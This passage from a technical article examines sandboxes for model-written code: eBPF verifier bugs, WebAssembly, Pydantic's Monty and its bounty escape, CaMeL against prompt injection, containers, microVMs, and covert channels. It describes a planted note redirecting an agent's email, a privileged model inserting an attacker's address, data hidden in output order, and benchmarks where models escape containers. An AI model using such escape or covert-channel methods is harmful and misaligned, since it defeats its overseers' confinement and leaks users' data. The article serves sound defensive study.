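This rounds the address down to a multiple of 32, so a jump to 1,000 goes to 992. The validator requires the two instructions to be adjacent and in the same block, and treats them as a unit, so no jump can skip the rounding.

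Yee and colleagues prove that the processor can reach only instructions that the validator has examined. From any examined instruction, the processor can continue to the next one, which the validator also examined. It can also jump to a fixed address, which the validator has looked up in its list, or to a computed address, which the rounding moves to the start of a block. The validator also bans system calls, and a hardware feature confines reads and writes to the module's own region of memory.

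Native Client's validator had fewer than 600 C statements and checked about 30 megabytes of code a second. On a standard set of benchmarks, programs ran less than 5% slower on average, though the worst slowed by about 13%. Early tests still exposed critical defects in the validator, and contestants found more in a public contest Google ran in 2009. Yee and colleagues put a second sandbox around the first in case one of them failed. Google later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly.

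### How the eBPF verifier follows a program

Linux lets administrators load small programs into the kernel, such as ones that filter network packets or record which files other programs open. These programs, written in an instruction format called eBPF, run among the kernel's own data, so a write to a wrong address could be used to take over the machine. WebAssembly checks each address at run time, whereas the kernel has a verifier that tries to prove, before loading a program, that every memory access will be within bounds. The verifier therefore has to work out what values an address can take as well as its type.

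The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a verifier that simulates a program one instruction at a time and follows both sides of each branch. For each register, one of the processor's storage slots, it records whether the register holds a number or a pointer. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and which bits are known. For example, a byte read from a packet can be anything from 0 to 255. After the program multiplies it by 14, the range is 0 to 3,570 and the last bit must be 0. If the program then tests whether the result is greater than 8, the range starts at 9 on the path where the test is true and ends at 8 on the path where it is false.

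Here is a simplified version of the documentation's example of a bounds check:

```c
if (data + 14 > data_end)
    return 0;
type = *(u16 *)(data + 12);
```

The pointer `data` marks the first byte of a packet, and `data_end` marks the position just after the last. If the program continues past the test, the packet has at least 14 bytes, so the verifier marks bytes 0 to 13 as safe to read. The last line reads bytes 12 and 13, so the verifier accepts it. If the programmer had tested for only 13 bytes, or left out the test, the verifier would reject the program, even if every packet on that network had at least 14 bytes.

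Following every path takes a lot of computation, since 20 conditional branches in a row can produce about a million paths. The verifier skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case at the same instruction. It also stops and rejects the program after simulating a million instructions. Early versions rejected all loops, but since 2019 the verifier has accepted loops that it can follow to the end within this limit.

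### A safe program that the verifier rejects

The following program records what was running at some moment, first in the user's program and then in the kernel:

```c
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0) return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

Each call writes at most the stated number of bytes and returns how many it wrote. The second call starts where the first stopped and may use only the space that remains, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the starting point and the length separately. Each lies between 0 and 800, so the verifier calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

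In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) use this example to explain two research projects that bring proof-carrying code to eBPF. When the verifier can't establish that an access is safe, it expresses the condition as a formula, and a solver outside the kernel searches for a proof. The kernel then checks the proof, which for this program is 33 steps and 852 bytes long.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker used in one of the projects, which has about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted any conclusion written in the proof. An attacker could therefore forge a proof for an unsafe program. They wrote a replacement checker that runs 1.3 times as fast as the original, and proved it correct in Lean. The host must still trust the verifier to produce the right formula.

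### Bugs in the verifier

The verifier had about 2,000 lines of code in 2014 and more than 22,000 ten years later. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) searched the kernel's change log for 2021 and 2022 and confirmed 22 security-related bugs in the verifier. Six let programs read or write out of bounds, and five revealed kernel addresses.

Developers are still finding such bugs. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes a bug in how the verifier updates a register's range when a program overwrites the register. Suppose the register held 5, and the new value can be anything from 0 to 10. The verifier should have replaced the old range with the new one, but it kept only the values common to both and so treated the register as exactly 5. Any later bounds check that relied on that value could be wrong. OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) rates the flaw's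 severity at 8.8 out of 10.

According to *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026), a tool called Agni has proved that the verifier's range calculations for arithmetic and jumps are sound up to Linux 7.1-rc1. The bug with the overwritten register was in the code for memory access, which these proofs don't cover.

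Mistakes in range calculations are only one cause of vulnerabilities in the eBPF verifier. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) sorted 114 of them by cause. Thirty involved numbers and ranges, 29 involved pointers and types, and 21 came from the code that merges or skips paths or patches the program. The verifier accounted for 17.8% of the eBPF vulnerabilities in the sample.

### Who may load eBPF programs

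Linux once let ordinary users load some kinds of eBPF program and relied on the verifier to protect the kernel from them. In October 2021, a patch by Gupta (2021) disabled this access by default, as many Linux distributions had already done. The main reason was side-channel attacks that exploit the processor's speculative execution. The first version of the patch also mentioned a verifier flaw from that year.

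Letting only administrators load eBPF programs limits the harm from verifier bugs. A 2026 bug could make the verifier wrongly skip a path, but Red Hat rates it as only moderate in *CVE-2026-53081* because its systems have this restriction.

In December 2025 Maciej Żenczykowski, a developer at Google, proposed a setting that would block loading any more eBPF programs once a device had started. He called the eBPF verifier amazing but very complex, and thought it unrealistic to expect it ever to be completely secure. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, rejected the patch because Linux already had other ways to restrict loading. He didn't defend the verifier as a barrier against hostile code, and agreed that loading programs exposes more potential bugs than the other operations under discussion.

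If a host loaded eBPF programs from an adversarial generator, it would be relying on the verifier to catch hostile code. Linux no longer relies on the verifier for this by default, and instead blocks unprivileged users from loading eBPF programs.

### Is kernel verification untenable?

Jia and colleagues argue that even a perfect verifier wouldn't be enough to make eBPF safe. An eBPF program does much of its work by calling helpers, ordinary kernel functions that the verifier doesn't examine. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and about a third of them could each end up calling more than 500 other functions. They found 18 security-related bugs in helpers, besides the 22 in the verifier.

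They also wrote programs that broke the verifier's guarantees even though it had accepted them. One passed a helper a structure containing an invalid pointer, which crashed the kernel because the verifier hadn't checked the structure's contents. Another nested calls to a helper that repeats a function. The team ran it for 800 seconds and calculated that a larger version would run for millions of years.

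Jia and colleagues propose to replace the verifier with a safe subset of Rust. A trusted compiler outside the kernel would check and sign each program, and the kernel would stop programs that ran too long. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) develops this idea and adds evidence of the extra work the verifier creates for honest programmers. It examines 72 changes that developers made to popular eBPF projects to satisfy the verifier. The most common reason for a change, in 27 cases, was that a program had exceeded the verifier's limits.

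Cai and colleagues object that Rust adds its own runtime software to the trusted base. The helpers would also remain a problem, because a Rust program still has to call the kernel to do anything useful, although a richer language would need fewer helpers.

Other researchers keep the verifier but reduce what it has to prove. In *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions*, Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap use static checks for a program's interactions with the kernel, and run-time checks for its own memory and for termination. WebAssembly similarly divides its checks between the two stages.

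Vishwanathan and colleagues improve how the existing verifier handles paths that no real run can take. For example, if a register must hold 15, a branch for values up to 10 is impossible, but the verifier could record contradictory ranges, discard what it had calculated and continue down that path. This made it reject valid programs, though it didn't make accepted ones unsafe. In one such incident, a whole cluster of servers lost its network connection after a restart. Their fix detects the contradiction and drops the path, which increases checking time by an average of 1.48%.

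"Untenable" seems right for programs by an adversarial author, and too strong for programs by administrators who want protection from their own mistakes.

Even a correct verdict covers only some of the protections a host might need. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a program that passed the verifier but copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to the user for each file name it recorded. The verifier had confirmed that the destination was large enough, but it couldn't determine where the file name ended.

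### WebAssembly for model-written code

WebAssembly suits generated code better than eBPF does because it can give the code almost no power to affect anything outside itself. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes TOOLPRO, a system in which a model writes a short program that uses several online services. The program runs as WebAssembly and can affect the outside world only through a single imported function, so the host can inspect every request. If the program fails halfway and the system repairs it, the host returns the recorded results of changes already made instead of repeating them. A script that had sent 400 of 1,000 invoices could resume without sending any twice.

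WebAssembly's protection against malicious code depends on an engine without exploitable bugs and on imports that grant nothing harmful. If the host of a financial agent supplies a function that transfers money, a confined module can still transfer money to the wrong account. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for financial agents, therefore overstates the protection when it says that WebAssembly provides "bulletproof isolation" and that malicious code would remain permanently trapped.

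Models usually write Python, which doesn't compile easily to WebAssembly. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* therefore uses Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. The server sends the generated script to the user's browser as part of a web page, and Pyodide runs it there.

The validator in this design checks the interpreter, not the script, which is data in the module's memory. The host therefore doesn't have to ban `getattr` or hide attributes. A script can still reach a function that opens files, but that function opens them in a simulated file system inside the module. A bug in the interpreter's C code can corrupt only the module's own memory.

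NVIDIA mainly aims to protect the server and its other users, and its design does this well because the script never runs there. The user who asked the question has less protection. The browser keeps the script away from the user's files and camera, but Pyodide lets Python code call the page's JavaScript functions. Unless the host isolates the script from the rest of the page, the script may be able to read what the page displays and send requests in the user's name. NVIDIA's own example uses network access to download a charting library from a public collection of Python packages.

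For the order-management assistant, the server would run a checked query and send only tenant 7's rows to the browser. The script could then compute totals or draw a chart without access to the database. To enforce the clause against contacting other machines, the company would have to supply the libraries itself and block the page's other connections. The company should also use the script's results only for display, because users control their own browsers and the server can't rely on a total sent back from them.

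## What if the interpreter lacks the dangerous operations?

The standard Python interpreter can open files and network connections, so Pyodide relies on WebAssembly to keep scripts away from the host. A developer can instead write a new interpreter that lacks these operations. Such an interpreter can run almost any script without checking its text first, because the script has nothing dangerous to call.

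Monty, an open-source interpreter from the software company Pydantic, takes this approach. It runs a subset of Python, and its developers wrote it from scratch in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Unless the host grants more, a script can't read files or environment variables, contact other machines or start programs. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, Monty leaves these operations unimplemented rather than blocking them. A script can read the clock by default, which would let it time its operations, but the host can freeze the clock.

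### One call to the host

The order-management script from the first section wouldn't run in Monty, which has no pandas and no direct access to a database. The host could instead offer the script a single function, `get_orders`, and the generator could write:

```python
totals = {}
for o in get_orders("2026-09"):
    key = (o["customer_id"], o["name"])
    totals[key] = totals.get(key, 0) + o["amount_eur"]
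[key[1] for key in totals if totals[key] > 1000]
```

The call to `get_orders` takes three steps:

1. Monty runs the script until it reaches the call. Nothing inside the sandbox defines `get_orders`, so execution suspends, and the host receives the function's name and the argument `"2026-09"`.
2. The host looks for the name among the functions it has offered. If it finds `get_orders`, it runs its own ordinary code, which checks the month, adds the tenant number from the employee's login and queries the database.
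3. The host passes the rows back as plain data, and the script resumes where it stopped.

The script never holds a database connection, and it can't choose the tenant. The host can also delay the second step. Pydantic (2026) shows how to save a paused script and resume it later in another process, so an employee could approve a call the next morning. The host has to protect the saved copy from tampering, because Monty doesn't check where it came from.

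A filter such as pysandbox has to hide dangerous operations that already exist in the process, and a script can reach them if the filter misses a single route. In Monty, a script can assemble any function name from pieces, but the host still checks the finished name against its list. A script that follows references from one object to the next reaches only things that Monty implements.

The same principle applies to objects that the host shares. In one of Pydantic's examples, a script may read the owner and balance of a bank account and call `withdraw`, but not `close`. The lists of permitted attributes and methods start empty. If a permitted method returns another object, the script can't use that object unless the host has also set rules for it.

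Sandboxes built on existing interpreters still fail in the same way as earlier ones. OSV's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025) describes an agent library whose checks on Python's internal attributes were incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes a server that ran scripts in Pyodide but let them access the surrounding JavaScript, so a script could take over the server.

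### Is a subset of Python enough?

Monty supports functions, loops, simple classes and part of the standard library. Scripts can't install third-party packages, and their classes can't inherit from built-in types. The first public versions didn't support classes. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, the developer Willison (2026) thought the omission hardly mattered, since a model that gets an error message about a missing feature can rewrite its code without it.

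To test whether models work well this way, Pydantic compared agents that call tools one at a time with agents that write a Monty script to call the same tools. On long tasks, the scripts raised the success rate of seven of the eight models, from 14% to 58% for the weakest and from 86% to 92% for GPT-6 Astra. The eighth solved every task both ways. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, which reports these results, advertises a paid service built on Monty. Outsiders can't yet repeat the test because the software for it isn't public. The gains come from writing code instead of making separate calls, so they don't show that Monty does better than full Python would.

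### Start-up times

Pydantic argues that Monty starts much faster than a container. The figures in the table are Pydantic's own, from *Comparison to Alternatives*, and most were measured on one Apple computer in September 2026.

| Option | Start and run `1 + 1` | Run ten more commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, worker process already running | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Monty, new pool of workers | 5 ms | 0.4 ms |
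| Standard Python compiled to WebAssembly | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Ordinary Python process, no sandbox | 30 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Daytona, a remote sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide in the Deno runtime | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The first row favors Monty, whose worker is already running while the other options start from nothing. With a new pool, Monty starts about 39 times as fast as Docker, not 244 times. The last column also favors Monty. Monty keeps variables between commands, but the test made the other options rerun all the earlier commands each time, so they ran 55 commands instead of ten. Pydantic couldn't reproduce Daytona's advertised start-up times of less than 90 milliseconds.

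The difference in startup time barely matters for a single question. In Pydantic's demonstration, an agent took 9.1 seconds to compare the weather in two cities, and most of that was spent waiting for the model. Starting a Docker container would have added about 2%. Monty's small size is a stronger reason for a company with many users to choose it, since an idle worker needs about 2 megabytes of memory and one machine can run hundreds.

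### The first bounty

In April 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of Monty and read a secret on its server. The server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses. Less than 48 hours after the launch, Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs ran his own code on the server and read the secret from an environment variable.

Pydantic traced the escape to a combination of two bugs. The first was in a small part of Monty that its developers had marked `unsafe`, which makes the programmer, rather than Rust's compiler, responsible for memory safety. Rust normally lets a program change data only while nothing else is using it. Python objects often refer to one another, so applying this rule directly would have stopped a script from extending one list while reading a second. The developers wrote their own mechanism instead, which relied on an object never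 changing its type.

The second bug, in the garbage collector, broke that assumption. A garbage collector frees memory that a script no longer needs. Monty's collector starts from a set of objects in use, follows their references and frees whatever it can't reach. The starting set left out a list that Monty was still sorting, so the collector could free the list too early, and an object whose contents the attacker chose could take its place. The unsafe code kept using that object as a list. This is a use-after-free error, a kind that attackers have long used to take control of programs.

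Either bug alone would probably have caused only a crash or a wrong result. The developers had documented the assumptions behind the unsafe code and tested it with a tool that detects memory errors, but they hadn't considered how a faulty collector could affect it. They fixed the flaw by adding the missing objects to the starting set, and acknowledged that the design still didn't rule out another omission.

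The contest's simulated file system also had a weakness. A participant wrote to the path of the secret file, and others read that text and thought they had won. The developer responsible explained in Pydantic's updates that he had designed the file-system helper so badly that he misused it himself. The mistake was in the code around the interpreter, and every company that adopts Monty has to write that code itself.

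### Rounds two and three

The second round began at the end of May, with a $10,000 prize from Pydantic, Hugging Face and the software company Prefect. The server again had no other sandbox around Monty. Nobody escaped the sandbox or read either secret, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, though participants reported crashes and gaps in the resource limits.

A third round ran through August and offered up to $20,000. It added rewards for crashing the server and for reaching files outside a shared directory. Pydantic's product page lists its dates but no result. The company has since released version 1 of Monty and now runs a continuous bounty programme.

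The first round proved that a particular version of Monty was exploitable. A round without an escape is much weaker evidence of safety, and a large number of requests adds little to it, because most may be variations on the same few ideas. Finding a use-after-free bug usually requires studying the source code. Pydantic conceded that 1.5 million requests don't cover every possible attack.

After the first round, Pydantic also said it reflected well on Monty's design that more than a million attacks had found only one issue. But the full prize went to the first person to succeed, so other participants had little reason to keep looking afterward. Pydantic's own investigation found several more faults in the garbage collector.

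Prizes also attract only some attackers. Someone who could use an escape to read a company's customer records might prefer to keep the escape secret. Each result also applies only to the version attacked. Monty gained many features after May, and these may have introduced new bugs.

### Functions that grant too much

A contest server has little worth protecting beyond its secrets, so the contest couldn't test the functions that real hosts supply. These functions run outside the sandbox and can do anything the application can. Pydantic warns that Monty can't guarantee they are safe.

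If the company had written `get_orders(tenant, month)` instead, a script could request tenant 8's orders, and Monty would correctly pass the request on. A function called `run_sql(query)` would be worse, because the host would need all the query checks described in the earlier sections. The version in the example is safer because its only argument is a month, which the host can check against a short list.

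Functions that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. As in TACIT, a script that can call both `get_orders` and `send_email` can leak the order list.

### Time and memory

Monty can limit a script's memory and running time. It rejects expressions such as `'x' * 10**12`, the kind that can freeze ordinary Python, before trying to allocate the memory. Willison (2026) had a coding agent test the limits in May, and they appeared to work. In the open-source version, however, they are off until the host sets them.

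The time limit also counts only the script's own computation and pauses while the script waits for the host. A script that calls `get_orders` 10,000 times, at 20 milliseconds a call, would keep the database busy for 200 seconds while using little of its time limit, so the host has to limit the number of calls as well. The time limit resets for each new piece of code, so the host also has to keep its own total when an agent runs many scripts in a session.

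### Where an escape leads

Early versions of Monty ran inside the application's process, which let a script start in about 0.004 milliseconds. It also meant that anyone who escaped the sandbox gained access to the application's memory. Prefect, which uses Monty, said that with an embedded interpreter "a sandbox escape is a host compromise".

Monty's Python and JavaScript packages now run scripts in separate worker processes. If a script crashes the interpreter, only that worker crashes. Workers also start without the application's environment variables, so the secret that Kwan read would no longer be in the worker's memory.

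An escape from the interpreter is still serious, because the worker normally has the same operating-system permissions as the application and may be able to read the application's files. By default, one worker can serve 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, so a script that took over a worker could spy on later users. A host with several tenants should set that limit to one. Running the workers in a container or on another machine would keep an escaped script further from the application, and Pydantic sells a version that does this.

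### Do you need a full sandbox?

In its case for Monty, Pydantic argues that companies usually start with a complete computer and try to remove whatever is dangerous, and can easily miss something. Starting with nothing and adding a few functions leaves much less to review, so Monty's developers conclude that "you probably don't need a full sandbox".

Some programmers would rather run ordinary Python in an operating-system sandbox. Models already write full Python and other languages well, so they see no reason to restrict models to a smaller version of one. They also point out that coding agents are useful largely because they can work with files, networks and installed programs. One critic didn't trust the agent software either, and preferred to sandbox the whole agent. Monty wouldn't address that concern, because it confines only the script an agent writes.

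The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Pydantic itself recommends a container or virtual machine for agents that install packages or run build tools. It also describes a sandbox that runs the standard interpreter with any package the user wants and still sends outside requests through host functions. A company can therefore keep its list of host functions and switch to a different sandbox. For the order-management assistant, Monty would be enough to add up last month's orders, but a sales forecast that needs a statistics package would require full Python and a stronger boundary around it. Willison's experiment combined the two ideas by running Monty inside WebAssembly, so a script that escaped Monty would still be confined.

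### CaMeL and the origin of values

None of these boundaries solves the problem of `get_orders` and `send_email`. The host function that sends an email receives the address and message as plain text, so it can't determine whether the address came from the employee or from an instruction that a stranger planted in a delivery note.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that runs generated code in an interpreter that records where each value came from. CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program but never sees the data. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools.

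Suppose an employee writes, "Send last month's totals to our accountant. Her address is in the notes." The privileged model might produce this program:

```python
note = read_note("accountant")
address = extract("the accountant's email address", note)
totals = monthly_totals("2026-09")
send_email(to=address, body=totals)
```

The `extract` function calls the quarantined model. If an attacker has edited the note, that model may return the wrong address, but the attacker can't add a fifth line, because the program was complete before either model saw the note.

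The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. When the program computes a value c from a and b, the labels combine as follows:

sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

A message that includes both a customer's note and the sales totals therefore has both sources, and only people who may read both parts may receive it. (The paper calls these labels capabilities, although they don't grant any power by themselves.)

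Before every tool call, CaMeL passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, a short function that the host wrote. The policy for `send_email` could allow a message if the employee typed the address or if the recipient may already read the contents. Here the address came from a note that others can edit, and only tenant 7's staff may read the totals. Whether or not anyone had tampered with the note, CaMeL would stop and prompt the employee, who could notice an unfamiliar address.

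Information can also escape through a branch, as in the earlier program that printed 1 or 0 depending on a secret total. CaMeL has a strict mode that adds the labels of a condition to everything inside the branch. If a program sends a message only when the condition holds, the absence of a message can still reveal that the condition was false. The paper also describes leaks through errors and timing.

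On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. It typically used almost three times as many tokens. The design doesn't suit tasks such as "do whatever this email asks", because the privileged model has to write a program without knowing what the email contains. CaMeL also isn't designed to stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading, since no tool call breaks the policy.

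CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the privileged model is trustworthy and the data is hostile. CaMeL treats any text the privileged model writes directly into the program as coming from the user. A model with its own aims could therefore write a stranger's address into the last line, and a policy that trusts addresses from the user would accept it. To guard against such a model, the host would have to compare addresses with a list the model can't change.

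### Work after CaMeL

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that the original design fully trusts the user's request, even though users often paste in text that somebody else wrote. They propose screening requests first and saving the strictest controls for the riskiest tools. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data and checks policies before tool calls. It lets the main model choose each step as it goes, and hides untrusted data from the model when necessary.

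*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The model writes a complete plan, with branches for what might appear, before it sees any screen content. On OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks, these agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without this restriction. An attacker can't add steps to the plan, but can still use a misleading button or message to steer the agent into the wrong branch, where the plan allows every step.

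## What does a container or virtual machine guarantee, and where does it fail?

Monty and WebAssembly put a boundary inside a process, between a script and the software that runs it. A host can instead run ordinary Python, assume a hostile script controls the whole process, and limit what that process can do to the rest of the machine. This works for any language and any package, because every program needs system calls to affect anything outside its own memory. Boundaries around a process differ mainly in how much of the host kernel a hostile script can reach.

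### Restricted processes and containers

The lightest boundary is an ordinary process with fewer rights. The host runs the script under a user account that can open only the files it needs, and limits its memory and running time. On Linux, the host can add seccomp, a filter that checks every system call and refuses any that aren't on an allowlist. The filter receives the call's number and numerical arguments. It can't reliably check a file name, because the name is in the script's memory and the script could change it after the check, so file permissions have to control which files the script can open.

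Each system call on the allowlist runs kernel code, and a bug in that code may let the script take over the machine. The restrictions barely slow the script down. The main difficulty is writing the allowlist, because pandas crashes if a call it needs is missing, and a new version of pandas may need calls that the old one didn't.

A container gives the script its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network connections. The company can package Python and pandas together and start a fresh copy for each question. Docker, the best-known container software, applies a seccomp filter by default. The filter has to work with almost any program, so it blocks only about 44 of Linux's more than 300 system calls.

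All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. A hostile script in a container can attack much of the same kernel code as an ordinary program outside it, and one exploitable bug can expose the host and every other container. The container software and its settings must also be correct. In return, containers start in a fraction of a second and run calculations at almost full speed. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a container alone is generally not a strong security boundary and should, as a bare minimum, run inside a virtual machine.

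### gVisor and Firecracker

Google's gVisor, released in 2018, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When a script opens a file, gVisor handles the system call itself and uses only a small set of the host kernel's calls. To escape, a hostile script would usually have to exploit one bug in gVisor and then another in the parts of the host's kernel that gVisor uses.

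gVisor's extra layer slows system calls. Young and colleagues measured it in 2019 and found that simple calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in a normal container and that opening a file could take 216 times as long. Google has since redesigned how gVisor handles both, so current versions are probably faster. The delay hardly affects a calculation such as adding up orders, but it can slow importing pandas, which opens hundreds of small files. gVisor also lacks some Linux features, so a few programs don't run in it.

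Amazon's Firecracker starts a small virtual machine, or microVM, for each sandbox. The script gets a complete Linux kernel of its own, and the processor's hardware keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's. A script that takes over this guest kernel still controls only the microVM. To get further, it needs a flaw in one of these:

- Firecracker itself, which has about 50,000 lines of code and imitates only a few devices
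- KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines
- the host code that handles the microVM's disk and network traffic
- the processor

A companion program called the jailer confines Firecracker in case a script takes it over.

Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that a microVM started within 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 megabytes of memory on top of the guest's own. Each guest also needs memory for its own kernel, and the host needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which many rented cloud servers don't provide. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest cloud providers typically use gVisor or microVMs, while much open-source agent software still relies on plain Docker containers.

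### The order script in a microVM

Suppose the company runs the ten-line Python script from the first section in Firecracker. The host copies tenant 7's rows from the two permitted tables into a new `sales.db`. It starts a microVM with that file and no network connection, runs the script for at most ten seconds, collects the printed text and destroys the microVM. Nobody reads the script, which might do any of these things:

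| What the script does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Contacts another machine | The attempt fails, because the microVM has no network device |
| Deletes the table `orders` | The script destroys only the copy |
| Asks for tenant 8's orders | The file contains none |
| Loops forever | The host stops the microVM after ten seconds |
| Adds up August's orders instead of September's | The employee gets the wrong names |
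| Prints every customer's order history | The text leaves the microVM as the answer |

The microVM can't detect the wrong month, because both versions of the script make the same kinds of system call. Printing the order history doesn't break the policy either, since the employee is allowed to see all of tenant 7's orders. But it leaks data if the output goes elsewhere, such as to a generator on another company's servers or into a report for a supplier.

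The host can restrict the output, for example by accepting only a list of names that appear in `customers`, which would keep out the order amounts. An adversarial generator could still hide information in the sequence of the names. Twenty names have 20! possible sequences, about 2.4 × 10^18, enough to carry 61 bits. Sorting the names alphabetically closes that channel, but the script can still signal up to one bit per customer by choosing which names to leave out.

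### Channels that no access rule covers

Butler Lampson described this difficulty in 1973, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. If the program tries to write the data to a file or send it in a message, access rules can stop it. But the program may also hide the data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the customer's bill in Lampson's example, or the list of names. Finally, it may use what Lampson called a covert channel, which is something nobody intended for communication, such as the load the program puts on the machine.

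A script could send data to another program on the same machine by alternating between heavy computation and idleness, which the other program can detect by timing its own work. At 100 bits a second, sending a 256-bit key would take less than three seconds. Restricting files and connections doesn't prevent this, because the script only needs the processor. The host can give each script a fixed share of processor time and return every answer after the same delay, but then quick scripts take as long as slow ones.

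Spectre, a family of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, can expose data that a program isn't allowed to read, whereas a covert channel carries data that it is allowed to read. To save time, a processor guesses which way a branch will go and carries out the next instructions in advance. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program may be able to infer secret data from those traces by measuring how long later operations take. The data can leak even when every permission check works correctly, because the program infers it from timing instead of reading it directly.

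Such attacks can cross between processes and, in some variants, between virtual machines on the same processor. Chip makers and kernel developers have added defences, many of which slow programs down, but researchers keep finding new variants. A host with especially sensitive data can give each tenant a separate physical machine, at a much higher price.

### Misconfigured sandboxes

Most of the sandbox failures reported in 2026 came from a misconfigured sandbox, a flaw in its boundary, an insecure permitted service, or trusted software outside the sandbox that acted on the sandboxed code's output, rather than from hidden channels.

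SandboxEscapeBench, a test by Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measures how well models exploit bad settings and known flaws. It puts a model in a container and asks it to read a file on the machine outside. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so an escape does no harm. The first version appeared in March 2026 with 18 scenarios across three layers. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software that runs each container or that container's settings, and six involve the kernel. Every scenario contains a planted weakness of a publicly documented kind.

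GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two best models at first, escaped in about half of all attempts. They often succeeded at the two easiest of five difficulty levels, which include common mistakes such as giving a container too many privileges. They escaped in 40% of attempts at the middle level and in none at the two hardest. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that no model had solved the kernel-level exploits. The paper reports some success on kernel tasks, so this must refer to the harder ones. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

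About two months later, Claude Mythos Preview passed that limit, solving every scenario at least once in five attempts. Part of the improvement may be due to its larger budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the original tests. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the model's own actions had crashed the sandbox. On a real host, a crash would end the attack and probably alert someone.

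The test shows what models can do with a weakness in a sandbox, but it doesn't show how many real sandboxes have one. Escape was the models' stated goal, and nobody was monitoring them. The test didn't cover hardware side channels or escapes from virtual machines.

A sandbox can also be less restrictive than its user assumes. Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, according to its documentation. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes an Amazon service whose "sandbox" mode was supposed to have no network access. It still let code look up internet addresses, and the security company BeyondTrust showed that those lookups could carry data out. Amazon said it allowed the lookups intentionally and told customers who needed complete isolation to use a different mode.

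### Flaws in the boundary

In August 2026 Vercel, a cloud company, offered up to a million dollars in prizes for breaking its sandbox. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, the service runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and Vercel relies on the microVM as the security boundary. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found a way to break out of the microVM, which he called PwnEscape.

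The flaw was in the part of the host's Linux kernel that processes network traffic from virtual machines, not in Firecracker or KVM. Gerke, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, traces it to a version of Linux from 2008 and says that Vercel had not misconfigured anything. That code was part of the trusted base and had contained the flaw for 18 years.

Blanco (2026) reports in *PwnEscape* that Yibelo could read fragments of the host's memory on Vercel's production service, but gained full control of a host only in his own laboratory. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, he ran Firecracker there as an administrator and without the jailer, which is not how companies are meant to use it. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the same attack would take over a properly configured host. The memory leak is still serious by itself,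 because each packet exposed about 32 bytes, the length of a 256-bit key. Amazon said the flaw didn't affect its own cloud services.

Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning and spent less than 700 dollars on it. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* mentions another recent virtual machine escape, Januscape, an earlier flaw in KVM itself that earned its finder 250,000 dollars from Google. The microVM in the order-management example has no network device, so its script couldn't have reached the code that PwnEscape exploits.

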